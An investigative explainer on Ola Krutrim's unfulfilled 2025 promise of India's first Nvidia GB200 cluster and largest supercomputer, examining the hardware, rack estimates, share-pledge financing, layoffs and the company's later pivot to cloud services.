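# Ola Krutrim's plan for India's first Nvidia GB200 cluster

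## What Krutrim announced, and how large the cluster would have been

Krutrim is an Indian artificial intelligence company that develops language models and rents out computing power. Its founder, Bhavish Aggarwal, also founded the ride-hailing company Ola, and Krutrim is part of the Ola group. On 4 February 2025, Krutrim said it would deploy India's first cluster of Nvidia GB200 chips by March and build the country's largest supercomputer by the end of the year. The GB200 is a module that contains two GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI models. A cluster is a large number of GPUs networked together so they can share a single job.

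The company was young when it made this promise. It closed its first funding round in January 2024, raising $50 million at a $1 billion valuation from investors led by Matrix Partners, according to The Tribune's *Ola’s Krutrim becomes India’s first AI firm to turn unicorn*. By May, Aggarwal had launched a cloud service, Krutrim Cloud, and was offering to compete with Microsoft and Google, according to Udayavani's *Ola’s AI platform to compete with global companies* (2024). Customers can rent two types of Nvidia GPU, the A100 and the H100, according to *Compute*, a page of Krutrim's technical documentation. The H100 belongs to the Hopper generation, which came just before the GB200's Blackwell generation, and the A100 is older still. Krutrim has since made renting out computing power its main business, recasting itself in 2026 as a provider of AI cloud services, according to CEO Insights India's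 *Krutrim Announces Strategic Pivot to AI Cloud Services*.

Krutrim had announced other hardware plans before the GB200 cluster. At an Ola event in August 2024, Aggarwal presented three families of chips that the company would design itself, Bodhi for AI, Sarv for general computing and Ojas for "edge" computing, which happens near the user instead of in a data centre. The first Bodhi chip was due by 2026, according to BW Disrupt's *Krutrim To Produce Its First AI Silicon Chip 'Bodhi 1' By 2026*. Krutrim also planned to expand its data centres from 20 megawatts to 1 gigawatt by 2028, a fiftyfold increase, Northeast Herald reported. The GB200 plan apparently does not date from this event, though people sometimes say it does. The trade publication DCD covered the chips, the design partners (Arm and Untether AI) and the data centres without mentioning GB200, and Krutrim appears not to have named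 the product in any other statement from 2024.

### Three claims in one announcement

In a press release on 4 February 2025, Krutrim announced "India's first GB200 cluster deployment along with NVIDIA", due to go live by March 2025, and said that it "aims to build" India's largest supercomputer by the end of the year. The hardware took up one line among the headlines and two sentences in the text. Most of the release covered a new research laboratory, an investment of $230 million in equity and debt, and a set of open-source models for Indian languages.

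On X, Aggarwal promised what the company had stated only as an aim. Entrepreneur India's *Bhavish Aggarwal Announces INR 2,000 Crore Investment for AI Lab* quoted his post, which repeated the March date and then said "we will make it the largest supercomputer in India by end of year". In his version, the GB200 cluster would itself grow into the supercomputer, whereas the press release had left open whether the two were the same machine.

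The announcement therefore contains three claims, which require quite different amounts of hardware. To have India's first GB200 deployment, Krutrim needed only to switch on a small system before anyone else did. It had possible rivals, including Tata Communications, which was planning to offer Blackwell GPUs in 2025, according to Dhupar's *Open for AI*, an October 2024 post on Nvidia's blog. To go live by March, Krutrim had to meet a deadline less than eight weeks away. Only the claim to the largest supercomputer in India depended on the system's size.

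Nvidia seems to have issued no statement about the cluster. Krutrim put out the press release alone, and it quotes Aggarwal but nobody from Nvidia. Dhupar's post named four Indian companies that were building or offering Nvidia systems (Yotta Data Services, Tata Communications, E2E Networks and Netweb), but not Krutrim. *India Fuels Its AI Mission With NVIDIA* (Puri), Nvidia's February 2026 survey of its Indian partners, does not mention Krutrim either. This is fairly weak evidence about whether there was a deal, because Dhupar wrote four months before the announcement, Nvidia has no duty to list every customer, and a cloud company can buy Nvidia hardware through a server maker. But the public evidence for the partnership comes only from Krutrim.

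### What a GB200 cluster is

Krutrim wrote only of a "GB200 cluster" and, in the headlines, a "supercluster". Most descriptions of GB200 hardware are of one product, the GB200 NVL72, and the evidence linking it to Krutrim is thin and comes from one article. Outlook Business' *Ola Krutrim to Invest Rs 10,000 Crore in Krutrim AI*, about a company event on 24 February 2025, reported that Krutrim was building India's largest AI computing clusters, "which are named GB200 and NVL72". Those are names of Nvidia products, not clusters, so the reporter had evidently misunderstood something, though somebody at the event had probably mentioned the NVL72. Krutrim could plausibly have meant Nvidia's smaller GB200 system, the NVL4, which has four GPUs and two processors. Puri noted that Netweb was manufacturing it in India. The NVL72 is still the more likely choice for a company that wanted a very large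 machine for AI.

The NVL72 holds 36 GB200 modules in a rack, a cabinet about the height of a person. According to Nvidia, each module joins two Blackwell GPUs to one Grace CPU, a general-purpose processor that feeds them data. Each module has 372 gigabytes of fast GPU memory. In the version that the server maker Supermicro (2025) sells, two modules sit side by side in each flat tray, and 18 trays slide into the rack. Together, the modules have 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and 13.4 terabytes of GPU memory.

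NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between GPUs, sets the rack apart from a cabinet of ordinary servers. It lets every GPU in the rack exchange data directly with every other at 1.8 terabytes per second, counting both directions, or about 130 terabytes per second for the whole rack. Salvator writes in *NVIDIA Blackwell Now Generally Available in the Cloud* that the 72 GPUs can act as a single massive one. To build anything larger, an operator joins several racks over a conventional high-speed network such as InfiniBand, which Salvator puts at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second for each GPU. NVLink carries 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, so a GPU can send data to another in its own rack eighteen times as fast as to one in the next rack.

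That gap explains why the design suits large models. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs a terabyte of memory even at one byte per parameter, while a single Blackwell GPU holds 186 gigabytes. The operator has to split the model over several GPUs, which then exchange intermediate results for every word they produce. The traffic is especially heavy in a mixture-of-experts model, which consists of many sub-networks and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. With 72 GPUs on one fast link, the operator can spread the sub-networks over dozens of chips without using the slower network, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives this as the reason the rack dominates at running such models.

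Nvidia, the seller, projects larger gains. It expects Blackwell systems to run a model of this type with 1.8 trillion parameters thirty times as fast as H100 systems, and to train one four times as fast. The thirtyfold figure assumes that each user receives a new token (a word or part of one) every 50 milliseconds, a demanding condition that favours the faster link. The training figure compares clusters with almost equal numbers of GPUs, about 32,800 each, and is perhaps a better guide to what a company like Krutrim would have gained by choosing Blackwell.

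Exxact, a vendor of such systems, rates one module at 2,700 watts, so the 36 modules in a rack come to about 97 kilowatts, before the switches and other parts. Fans cannot easily remove that much heat from one cabinet, so the NVL72 has pipes that carry liquid past the chips. Supermicro's version includes a cooling unit with a capacity of 250 kilowatts, and the company sells separate equipment for buildings that have no cooling tower or water supply. A cloud company that wants to add these racks to an existing data centre may therefore have to change the building as well as buy the machines, which made March an ambitious date. The product was also very new. CoreWeave, an American company, became the first cloud provider to make it generally available around the time of Krutrim's announcement.

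### How many racks would have made it India's largest

Neither Krutrim nor the press coverage gave a number of racks or GPUs, but it is possible to work out how many Krutrim would have needed to build India's largest supercomputer. The obvious machine to beat is Yotta Data Services' Shakti Cloud, which Nvidia described as India's fastest AI supercomputing infrastructure in *Yotta CEO Sunil Gupta on Supercharging India’s Fast-Growing AI Market*.

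TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking, is the usual authority on the size of supercomputers. It ranks machines by how fast they solve a very large set of equations in double precision (using 64-bit numbers). TOP500's *Shakti Cloud, Yotta Data Services Private Limited* lists a measured speed of 84.31 petaflops and a theoretical peak of 102.8 petaflops. One petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. The machine entered the ranking at number 28 in November 2025, so its speed is close to what Krutrim would have had to beat at its own deadline.

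Nvidia gives the double-precision peak of one NVL72 rack as 2,880 teraflops, or 2.88 petaflops. The sum is then short:

102.8 ÷ 2.88 = 35.7

Krutrim would have needed 36 racks, which hold 2,592 GPUs. This estimate compares theoretical peaks because Nvidia's figure is theoretical and real machines fall short of their peak performance. Shakti Cloud, for example, reached 82% of its peak in the test. The number of racks also depends somewhat on the date of the specification. When Nvidia unveiled the product, the hardware vendor AMAX (2024) listed 3,240 teraflops per rack, which would have reduced the number needed to 32. In either case the modules would have drawn about 3 to 3.5 megawatts, well within the 20 megawatts of data-centre capacity that Krutrim reported in August 2024.

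Counting GPUs gives a very different result. Nvidia says Shakti Cloud has more than 16,000 H100s. At 72 GPUs per rack, Krutrim would have needed at least 223 racks to match that number, six times the earlier figure. The modules in those racks alone would have drawn almost 22 megawatts, more than Krutrim's entire capacity in 2024.

The two answers differ so much mainly because they seem to describe different amounts of hardware. TOP500 lists 294,336 "cores" for Shakti Cloud. The ranking normally counts each of an H100's 132 processing blocks as a core, along with the CPU cores. If each server has eight H100s and two 56-core CPUs, the standard arrangement for the Dell model in the listing, the total corresponds to exactly 252 servers and 2,016 GPUs. Yotta thus appears to have entered about an eighth of its fleet. On these figures, each H100 contributes 51 teraflops to the peak, compared with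 40 for each of the newer GPUs in an NVL72.

Double precision matters for weather forecasts and physics simulations, but AI developers rarely need it. They mostly train models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, where Blackwell has a large advantage. Nvidia puts Shakti Cloud at 16 exaflops (16,000 petaflops) of AI computing, or one petaflop per H100, which is roughly the chip's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. An NVL72 rack is rated at 360 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The Shakti Cloud figure apparently does not. Without sparsity, a rack's speed is 180 petaflops, and matching Shakti Cloud would take 89 racks, compared with 45 at the higher rating.

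Double-precision speed has become a poor guide to how well a rack handles AI work. Nvidia rates the GB300 NVL72, which succeeds the GB200 NVL72 and has the same number of GPUs, at only 100 teraflops in double precision. A company would need more than a thousand GB300 racks to match Shakti Cloud's listed peak, although for most AI work they are at least as good as the GB200 racks they replace.

Krutrim never said which measure it had in mind. Since it wanted the machine for AI, the estimate of 89 racks, or about 6,400 GPUs, is probably the fairest test of the claim. But most people would look up the largest supercomputer on TOP500, where Krutrim could have replaced Shakti Cloud as India's largest with 36 racks. A first installation of one or two racks would have been enough to justify the words "India's first GB200 cluster", but far too small to be the largest on any of these measures.

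### The Lenovo partnership

In early March 2025, with the GB200 cluster due within weeks, Krutrim announced Lenovo as its partner for the supercomputer. Navendu Agarwal, Ola's chief information officer, told an audience at a Lenovo event in Mumbai that the two companies were building "the largest supercomputer of India". Business Today's *Ola’s Krutrim partners with Lenovo to build India’s largest supercomputer* (2025) reported that Bhavish Aggarwal confirmed this on X and invited the public to suggest names for the machine. His post gave no date except "soon".

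It is not clear how this project relates to the GB200 cluster. Business Today treated the Nvidia deal as an earlier and separate partnership. But Aggarwal had promised in February to turn the GB200 cluster into India's largest supercomputer, and Krutrim is unlikely to have planned two such machines. Lenovo makes servers, many with Nvidia chips, so the simplest reading is that Lenovo was going to supply or assemble the machine Aggarwal had already announced. Neither company seems to have confirmed this. DCD noted that no further information about the system was available and asked Lenovo for details.

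Agarwal said Krutrim would use the machine to develop Krutrim 3, a language model with 700 billion parameters, according to both DCD and Vishwakarma, in *Bhavish Aggarwal's AI startup Krutrim partners with Lenovo*. Business Today quoted him as saying 350 billion in the same speech. Even that would have been a big increase from the company's latest model, Krutrim-2, which had 12 billion. At two bytes per parameter, a finished 700-billion-parameter model would take up about 1.4 terabytes, a tenth of the GPU memory in one NVL72 rack, so Krutrim could have run it on very little hardware. But training it would have required a large cluster, because the GPUs must process an enormous quantity of text and adjust the parameters as they go.

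DCD relayed a claim from the news site Tech in Asia that, according to Agarwal, the Lenovo supercomputer would use Krutrim's own chips. This conflicts with the other reports, because a GB200 cluster runs on Nvidia's GPUs. If the claim was right, either the plan had changed within a month or the Lenovo machine was not the GB200 cluster. However, Agarwal's words, as Vishwakarma quoted them, do not support the claim. He described the supercomputer and then added that "we are also building the foundational models and our own chip", which makes the chip a separate project.

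The chip's schedule also suggests that the supercomputer was to run on Nvidia's chips, as Aggarwal had said in February. In August 2024, Untether AI (2024) described the hardware it was developing with Krutrim as intended for running and fine-tuning models, with new silicon by 2026. At a Krutrim event, apparently the one in February 2025, an Ola executive said that the company was testing Bodhi for running models and hoped to use it for training by 2027-28, according to Outlook Business' *Ola Krutrim Tests In-House AI Chip ‘Bodhi’ for Inferencing*. On that schedule, Krutrim could not have used Bodhi to train a 700-billion-parameter model in a supercomputer due at the end of 2025. Most likely the report treated two of Aggarwal's projects as one.

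## What the promised investment consisted of

In February 2025, Krutrim announced an investment of Rs 2,000 crore (about $230 million; a crore is ten million), which it described as a mix of equity and debt, and a "commitment" of Rs 10,000 crore (roughly $1.2 billion) by the following year. Neither sum was a budget for the GB200 cluster. Vardhan reported in *Bhavish Aggarwal launches Krutrim AI Labs with Rs 2,000 Cr investment* that the money would pay for the new laboratory and its models, and Krutrim appears never to have given a separate figure for Nvidia hardware. Of this money, only about Rs 250 crore of borrowing is easy to trace in public sources.

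### Who was supposed to pay

Reports differ on the total Krutrim promised. Shinde (2025), in *Aggarwal injects ₹2K cr into Krutrim, open-sources its AI*, wrote that Aggarwal would invest an additional Rs 10,000 crore, bringing the total to Rs 12,000 crore. Digital Watch's *Ola founder invests $230M in Indian AI startup Krutrim* gave the total as $1.15 billion, including the first sum. The press release is consistent with both accounts.

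TechCrunch's *SoftBank-backed billionaire to invest $230M in Indian AI startup Krutrim* (2025) cites an unnamed source as saying that Aggarwal was financing the $230 million largely through his family office, the firm that manages his personal wealth. He would then seek "the remainder" of the $1.15 billion from outside investors. This is probably the better account, because Krutrim was trying to raise money from investors by April. If it is right, the company still had to find about $920 million, and what it called a commitment was a fundraising target.

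Even the first sum is hard to classify as equity or debt. Equity is money investors pay for shares, which the company never has to return, while debt has to be repaid with interest. Krutrim declined to give Shinde details of the fundraising. Shinde still counted the whole Rs 2,000 crore as money raised, added the $50 million venture round of January 2024, and arrived at $280 million. Vardhan covered the same announcement but put the total raised to date at $75 million, evidently leaving out the new money.

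The $75 million seems to combine the venture round with $24 million that Krutrim borrowed from Matrix Partners in October 2023. Manchanada (2023) first reported the loan in *Bhavish Aggarwal’s AI startup raises $24 Mn debt from Matrix*. Krutrim borrowed the money by issuing debentures, a type of bond, which would turn into shares when the company next raised equity, according to Venture Intelligence's *Bhavish Aggarwal's AI startup Krutrim SI Designs raises $24-M from Matrix Partners*. The January 2024 total could therefore already include the $24 million, in which case the $75 million counts it twice. Either way, Krutrim had raised between $50 million and $75 million from venture investors when it promised to spend more than a billion.

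### Borrowing against Ola Electric

The best-documented money is a loan that Aggarwal backed with his shares in Ola Electric, the scooter maker he also runs. Ola Electric listed on the stock market in August 2024, and Aggarwal owned about 30% of it. It has to tell the stock exchanges when its promoter (the Indian term for a founding or controlling shareholder) pledges shares as security, so this part of Krutrim's finances is on the public record.

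In a share pledge, a shareholder offers shares as collateral for a loan and keeps owning them as long as the borrower pays. If the borrower fails to repay, the lender can take the shares and sell them. The weakness is that the debt is fixed while the shares' value changes daily. Lenders therefore ask for shares worth well over the loan, and if the price falls sharply, they may demand more collateral or start selling, which can push the price down further, according to the investment firm Equentis's blog.

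Aggarwal could not pledge his Ola Electric shares at first because they were still in a lock-in period after the listing. Instead, he signed non-disposal undertakings, which are promises to the lenders not to sell or transfer the shares. The first covered 1.1% of Ola Electric, according to Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal's 1% Share Pledging Plans* in December 2024. The second, in March 2025, added 58.8 million shares as security for debentures that Krutrim had issued on 21 and 24 February, according to Inc42's *Bhavish Aggarwal Pledges Additional 5.88 Cr Ola Electric Shares For Krutrim Debt*. Krutrim was thus still borrowing nearly three weeks after it announced the Rs 2,000 crore as an investment made that day.

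Ola Electric's *General Update Regarding Creation of Pledge on Promoter Shares* (2025), filed in September, reports that Aggarwal had encumbered a total of 107,170,404 shares, equal to 2.43% of the company and about 8% of his own holding. The borrower was Krutrim Data Centre Private Limited, and the lenders were funds and finance companies of the Avendus and InCred groups, along with India Credit Opportunities Fund II. The lock-in on these shares had expired by then, so Aggarwal replaced the undertakings with a pledge.

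The filing gives no loan amount. Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal Pays ₹20cr Collateral to Prop Up Pledged Ola Electric Shares*, citing Bloomberg, put it at Rs 250 crore, with interest rates of 14.9% to 15.9%. That is an eighth of the Rs 2,000 crore. The interest came to Rs 37–40 crore a year, more than a third of Krutrim's revenue at the time.

By 6 March 2025, Ola Electric's share price had fallen more than 40% since the first undertaking, to Rs 56.40, and the tied-up shares were worth Rs 604 crore, or 2.4 times the loan. On 5 June the price closed at Rs 49.06, which reduced the shares' value to 2.1 times the loan. By then Aggarwal had added about Rs 20 crore in cash to the collateral, according to Sachdev and Das (2025) in *CEO Tops Up Collateral as Ola Shares Slump*. Their sources said he did so voluntarily and that no lender had made a margin call, a formal demand for more security.

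The terms of the loan are not public, but a hypothetical example shows why he might have wanted to pay early. If the lenders required shares worth twice the debt, they could have demanded more collateral once the share price fell below Rs 46.65, only 5% under the June close. If they subtracted the Rs 20 crore in cash from the debt, that threshold would have been about Rs 43.

The share price kept falling, and Aggarwal pledged more shares. In the September quarter he pledged another 2% of his holding to secure a loan from Aditya Birla Capital to a group company that Ola Electric did not name, according to *Aggarwal pledges 2% of Ola Electric for group firm's loan* (Kartik, 2025). *Bhavish Aggarwal Increases Share Pledge in Ola Electric* (Dubey, 2025) reported that a further pledge on 5 December took the total to about 13% of his holding. Four days later the share price touched Rs 33.1. It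 is unclear how much of this later borrowing, if any, was for Krutrim. Some of the newly pledged shares may have been extra collateral for the old loan.

Between 16 and 18 December 2025, Aggarwal sold 2.19% of Ola Electric in three blocks for about Rs 324 crore, according to Arihant Capital's *Ola Electric rallies after promoter completes stake monetisation* (2025). He received Rs 31.90 a share for the last block, roughly a third of the price when he signed the first undertaking. Ola Electric (2025) stated that he had used the money to repay a "promoter-level loan" of about Rs 260 crore, which released all the pledged shares, equal to 3.93% of the company.

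Most of this was very probably the Krutrim debt. The amount is close, the released shares included those pledged for Krutrim's debentures, and sources quoted in Free Press Journal's *Ola Electric Founder Bhavish Aggarwal Sells Shares* said the pledge had served to "seed fund" the startup. In effect, the founder replaced the lenders' money with his own. It is unclear whether Krutrim now owes him that money or gave him shares for it. Aggarwal has not pledged shares for Krutrim since. He pledged 4.32% of Ola Electric in autumn 2026, but only to buy new shares in Ola Electric, according to a company update carried by the stockbroker Zerodha.

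### The outside round

Krutrim had much less success with investors. In April 2025, *Ola pares funding target for its AI venture to $300mn* (Kartik and Das, 2025) reported that Aggarwal had cut the target for a new round from about $500 million to at most $300 million because investors showed little interest. Krutrim had hired Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan and SBI Capital Markets, but had no concrete offers. Even the original target was only a little over half of the $920 million that, by TechCrunch's account, Krutrim still had to find. According to *Bhavish Aggarwal's Krutrim in talks to raise $300 Mn* (Vardhan), the round would have been the company's first since January 2024. This again suggests that no new outside shareholder had contributed to the Rs 2,000 crore.

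There is no public evidence that the round closed at any size or that the Rs 10,000 crore was raised or spent, and the year Aggarwal set for it is nearly over. Outlook Business' *Ola's Krutrim in Crisis*, published in early 2026, found no external funding beyond the first $50 million and described the Rs 10,000 crore as "yet to materialise". The funding finding holds for equity but not for the debentures. Industry insiders blamed the lack of a successful product. By May 2026 the company no longer presented itself as seeking capital. Rediff's *Krutrim's Strategic Pivot* (2026) reported that it had "no immediate requirement for external funding, including from its founder".

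### How many racks the money could have bought

Krutrim disclosed no price for its GB200 hardware, and Nvidia does not publish one for the NVL72, the 72-GPU rack that Krutrim most likely had in mind. This estimate is therefore illustrative and uses assumed prices. If a rack costs $3 million and networking, storage, power and cooling add another third, the total is $4 million per rack. Rs 2,000 crore would then buy 57 racks (4,104 GPUs), and Rs 10,000 crore would buy 287 racks (20,664 GPUs).

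Those numbers can be compared with the three estimates of what Krutrim needed to match or beat Yotta's Shakti Cloud. The last two columns give the highest cost per rack, including everything around it, at which each sum would have been enough, so readers can check other prices against it.

| Measure of "largest" | Racks needed | Cost at $4 million a rack | Highest affordable cost per rack with Rs 2,000 crore | Highest affordable cost per rack with Rs 10,000 crore |
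|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-precision speed, as in the TOP500 ranking | 36 | $144 million (Rs 1,250 crore) | $6.4 million | $31.9 million |
| 16-bit speed for AI work | 89 | $356 million (Rs 3,100 crore) | $2.6 million | $12.9 million |
| Number of GPUs | 223 | $892 million (Rs 7,800 crore) | $1.0 million | $5.2 million |

On these assumptions, the first $230 million could have paid for India's highest-ranked machine on the TOP500 list with money left over, but not for the country's largest AI machine. Adding the $300 million round would have brought the total to $530 million, or 132 racks, which would have been enough for the largest.

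This treats all the money as available for hardware, which is too generous. Krutrim was reportedly spending $4 million to $5 million a month more than it earned, according to Sil's *Can Bhavish Aggarwal Drag Ola Krutrim Out Of The Rut?*. A year at that rate would have used up $48 million to $60 million and left enough for 42 to 45 racks. The Rs 250 crore (about $29 million) that Krutrim is known to have borrowed would have paid for seven racks, or for six or seven months of losses.

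### Whether Krutrim's income could have carried the plan

Krutrim had revenue of Rs 101.7 crore in FY25, the financial year that ended in March 2025, and almost 90% of it came from Ola group companies, Sil reported. Customers outside the group therefore paid it a little over Rs 10 crore in the year it announced the supercomputer.

The group was not a promising source of growth either. Outlook Business' *Ola Cabs Loss Widens To ₹662.4 Crore In FY25* reported that the ride-hailing company's revenue fell by about 42% that year, to Rs 1,170.9 crore, while its loss doubled. Ola Electric's operating revenue fell 43% from a year earlier in the second quarter of FY26, according to Dubey.

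Krutrim's own results then improved. For FY26 it reported revenue of about Rs 300 crore and its first annual profit, with an after-tax margin of more than 10%, which implies a profit of at least about Rs 30 crore. It also claimed more than 25 large enterprise customers and said that outside clients had taken up most of its GPU capacity, according to the company statement carried in Daily Excelsior's *Krutrim announces strategic pivot to AI cloud services*. But Krutrim did not name the new customers, and Entrepreneur India's *Krutrim Shifts to AI Cloud, Reports INR 300 Cr Revenue in FY26* questioned how much of the revenue came from outside the group. The profit also came after Krutrim chose to pause its chip designs and concentrate on its cloud business. Having given up its most expensive projects, Krutrim could truthfully say it needed no more money, but that tells us little about whether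 it could have afforded them.

Krutrim could not have paid for the promised investment out of profits. At a profit of Rs 30 crore a year, it would need 67 years to save Rs 2,000 crore and more than three centuries to save Rs 10,000 crore. Borrowing at the 15% interest rate it had been getting would have been nearly as difficult. Interest on Rs 2,000 crore would be Rs 300 crore a year, equal to its FY26 revenue, and interest on Rs 10,000 crore would be five times that.

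A cloud company expects to pay for a new machine by renting it out, not from its existing business. If Krutrim had borrowed the full Rs 2,000 crore at 15% to buy the 57 racks, and repaid the principal in equal parts over five years, it would have owed about Rs 700 crore in the first year. With 4,104 GPUs working day and night, that is roughly Rs 195, or $2.24, per GPU per hour, before electricity and staff. Krutrim might have been able to charge that much, but it would also have had to keep every GPU rented out. The Ola group could hardly have filled the machine alone, since Rs 700 crore is about 60% of what Ola Cabs took in during FY25. Nearly all the customers would have had to come from outside the group, and Krutrim was then earning about a seventieth of the amount it needed from such customers.

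## What would count as delivery, and what was delivered

When a company says it is deploying a cluster, the hardware may be on order, shipped, installed, running, or available to customers. Krutrim said its GB200 cluster would "go live" by March 2025, so it promised a running machine. The public evidence shows at most that Krutrim ordered the hardware, and the only public evidence of the order is one sentence in a business magazine.

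Each stage is better documented at other companies. AM Intelligence, an Indian data-centre company founded by the promoters of the energy group Greenko, has placed a "firm and binding order" for 9,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Rubin generation, which follows Blackwell. It disclosed the type of rack, the city, the power capacity and the delivery date, according to Entrepreneur India's *AM Intelligence to Deploy One of Asia's First NVIDIA Vera Rubin Clusters*. CoreWeave's GB200 racks offer a comparison for the later stages. By November 2024, Michael Dell had posted on X that his company was delivering them, according to DCD's *Nvidia redesigns 72-GPU AI server racks after Blackwell GPUs overheat*. CoreWeave demonstrated a working system that month. On 4 February 2025, the day of Krutrim's announcement, CoreWeave opened its racks to customers (CoreWeave, 2025), and Salvator published the region and product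 code they needed to rent one.

### The March 2025 target

In the press release that AIwire's *Krutrim Secures $230M for AI Research in India, Launches New Frontier Lab* (2025) reproduces, Krutrim named no site, server maker or customer for the cluster. The release is evidence that the company planned the cluster and set a date for it.

Only one sentence suggests that Krutrim placed an order. Outlook Business, reporting on the company's event in Gurugram on 24 February 2025, wrote that Krutrim had "already invested over Rs 2,000 crore" to build its GB200 clusters. This is the reporter's paraphrase, and it is hard to believe as it stands, because Krutrim had announced the same sum 20 days earlier for its laboratory and models and was still issuing debentures on the day of the event. The magazine later amended the article because the company clarified that its other figure, Rs 10,000 crore,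 was for Krutrim as a whole and not just for GPUs. The reporter may well have made the same mistake with the Rs 2,000 crore.

With five weeks left, the article quoted nobody saying the machine had arrived. Ola's Navendu Agarwal said Indian companies were making little use of the GPUs already available because "use cases are still being developed."

Agarwal and Aggarwal's statements about the Lenovo supercomputer in early March again described a plan. In July, Inc42's *Krutrim Lays Off Over 100 Employees In Fresh Job Cuts* still referred to the machine in the future tense. Krutrim had another obvious chance to announce news in February 2026, when India held a large AI summit in New Delhi. The company took a booth and promised to show its cloud platform, but none of its senior executives joined the panels and it announced no major product, according to Business Today's *What a miss* (2026).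 Nobody from Krutrim appears to have ever said that the GB200 cluster was installed or running.

The March date would have been difficult for almost any buyer. In October 2024, Morgan Stanley analyst Joseph Moore wrote that Nvidia had sold out of Blackwell chips for the next 12 months. DCD concluded that Nvidia would not fill new orders before late 2025. To receive racks by March, Krutrim would therefore have needed to order them by about autumn 2024, or buy from someone who had. At that time, it had not mentioned the GB200 in public.

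Nvidia's suppliers were also struggling to build the racks. In November 2024, after a production error had already delayed the GB200 by three months, The Information reported that the GPUs overheated when 72 of them were linked together. Engineers later described leaks in the liquid cooling, software bugs and faulty connections between chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. Nvidia's Taiwanese partners said they began shipping racks at the end of the first quarter of 2025. A customer supplied from those shipments would have been waiting for delivery at about the time Krutrim's cluster was supposed to be running.

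CoreWeave evidently got some of the few racks that were ready earlier. When Oracle, a far larger company than Krutrim, deployed the NVL72 in April 2025, it was still "among the first" cloud providers to do so, according to insideHPC's *Oracle Cloud Deploys NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2025). If Krutrim had kept to its schedule, it would have been one of the first companies in the world to deploy the system, as well as the first in India.

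None of this proves that Nvidia's problems delayed Krutrim, since there is no public evidence that Krutrim had chips on order. The reports of overheating and sold-out chips also came out months before the announcement, so Krutrim had good reason to know that March was a risky date when it made the plan.

### What Krutrim rents out now

The strongest direct evidence comes from Krutrim's own website. In May 2026, Krutrim's *Deploy AI with One-Click GPUs* advertised "the latest NVIDIA A100 and H100 GPUs", although neither had been Nvidia's latest for well over a year. It also described a network speed of 3.2 terabits per second, which fits the older hardware. That is enough for eight GPUs at 400 gigabits each, and an H100 server usually has eight, while a GB200 tray in the NVL72 has four.

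In October, Krutrim's *Transparent, flexible pricing for every need* still listed A100s and H100s but no Blackwell GPUs. The largest machine on the list is a set of eight H100s at Rs 1,700 an hour. The list also includes items as small as a quarter of a virtual processor at Rs 1.56 an hour and a separate charge for DNS queries, so Krutrim is unlikely to have left off its most valuable product by mistake.

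So ordinary customers could not rent a GB200 from Krutrim's price list 19 months after the deadline. It is less certain that Krutrim had none, because the company also offers dedicated clusters on reserved terms, and cloud providers often negotiate large contracts privately. In May 2026 Krutrim said it had committed most of its GPU capacity to outside customers, without saying which GPUs they were using.

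### The change of strategy

In the meantime, Krutrim had become much smaller. It cut some jobs in June 2025 (Inc42 reported over a dozen, Business Today dozens), more than 100 in July and about 50 in September. The cuts mainly affected the linguistics team, which worked on data in Indian languages. According to Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal's Ola Krutrim Cuts 50 More Jobs*, a spokesperson said in September that the team had completed the current phase of its data annotation project.

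Krutrim's headcount fell by far more than these rounds account for. Sil, writing for Inc42, cites sources who put it at more than 550 in August 2025 and roughly 150 to 160 in March 2026. The September round accounts for only an eighth of that loss of about 400 people. Krutrim also laid off AI researchers and chip engineers, but many others probably resigned. In early 2026, Outlook Business described teams of 30 engineers in which perhaps 15 were active and the rest were working out their notice or looking for other jobs.

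To build and run a large machine, Krutrim would have needed some of the people who left. Outlook Business reported that they included a senior cloud architect, a senior hardware architect and the head of software engineering for AI servers. Another former executive, from the cloud division, said he resigned over unrealistic deadlines. He said Amazon had taken about 25 years to bring its cloud service to its current standard, and Aggarwal wanted something similar in six months. His complaint was not about the GB200 cluster, but it makes the eight-week schedule easier to understand.

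In its May 2026 statement, carried by the news site Analytics Insight, Krutrim said it had paused chip design in late 2025 to concentrate on its cloud business, calling this a "deliberate reallocation of capital and talent". It pointed to its first annual profit as the result. In July it reportedly cut another 20 to 25 jobs, this time in product and engineering. Krutrim did not confirm the number and said it reviews its structure periodically, according to HRKatha's *Krutrim reportedly cuts 20–25 jobs in second round of layoffs* (2026).

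Krutrim's critics say it had taken on too much. One of Sil's sources, who knew the daily operations, said Aggarwal "never focused on one thing at a time". A founder who had used Krutrim's cloud thought the company had been too ambitious before its product had enough depth. Sil points out that Krutrim had been selling cloud services all along, so its new focus on cloud mostly meant shelving everything else. By May 2026 it had paused its large language models, and its chatbot, Kruti, had stopped working.

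Both sides agree that Krutrim was doing too many things, and they disagree mainly about whether it cut back voluntarily. The critics seem to explain the timing better. In spring 2025 Krutrim was still seeking money for the whole programme, and it narrowed its plans only after investors showed little interest. The profit does suggest that narrowing them was sensible.

Krutrim said it had paused chip design. It did not mention the GB200 cluster or the Lenovo supercomputer.

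### Never ordered, delayed, cancelled or private

Of the four obvious explanations for the missing cluster, a supply delay is the easiest to reject, at least as the only cause. It would explain a missed deadline in March 2025 and perhaps the lack of news that summer. But by May 2025 Nvidia's suppliers were rapidly expanding production, and an analyst expected the remaining risk to ease in the second half of the year. A buyer that still wanted GB200 racks in October 2026 could presumably have obtained them, or something newer.

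A private installation is harder to rule out. Krutrim might have kept the hardware for its own models, or leased all of it to one customer who wanted no publicity. But Krutrim had advertised the cluster as India's first, so it had reason to announce the installation. It also had strong reasons to mention it in May 2026, when it was presenting itself to large companies as a serious cloud provider. Private use for training would have made sense in 2025, when Krutrim was planning a 700-billion-parameter model, but not after it paused that work.

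Krutrim's income is not evidence of an undisclosed GB200 cluster either. At the one-year price of Rs 173 an hour, an H100 rented around the clock brings in about Rs 1.5 million a year. Around 2,000 of them would earn the whole Rs 300 crore that Krutrim reported for FY26, without revenue from any other service, and that is a plausible number for a company that advertises clusters of more than 1,000 GPUs. Public sources cannot rule out that Krutrim has a rack or two on a private contract, but a machine big enough to be India's largest would be much harder to hide.

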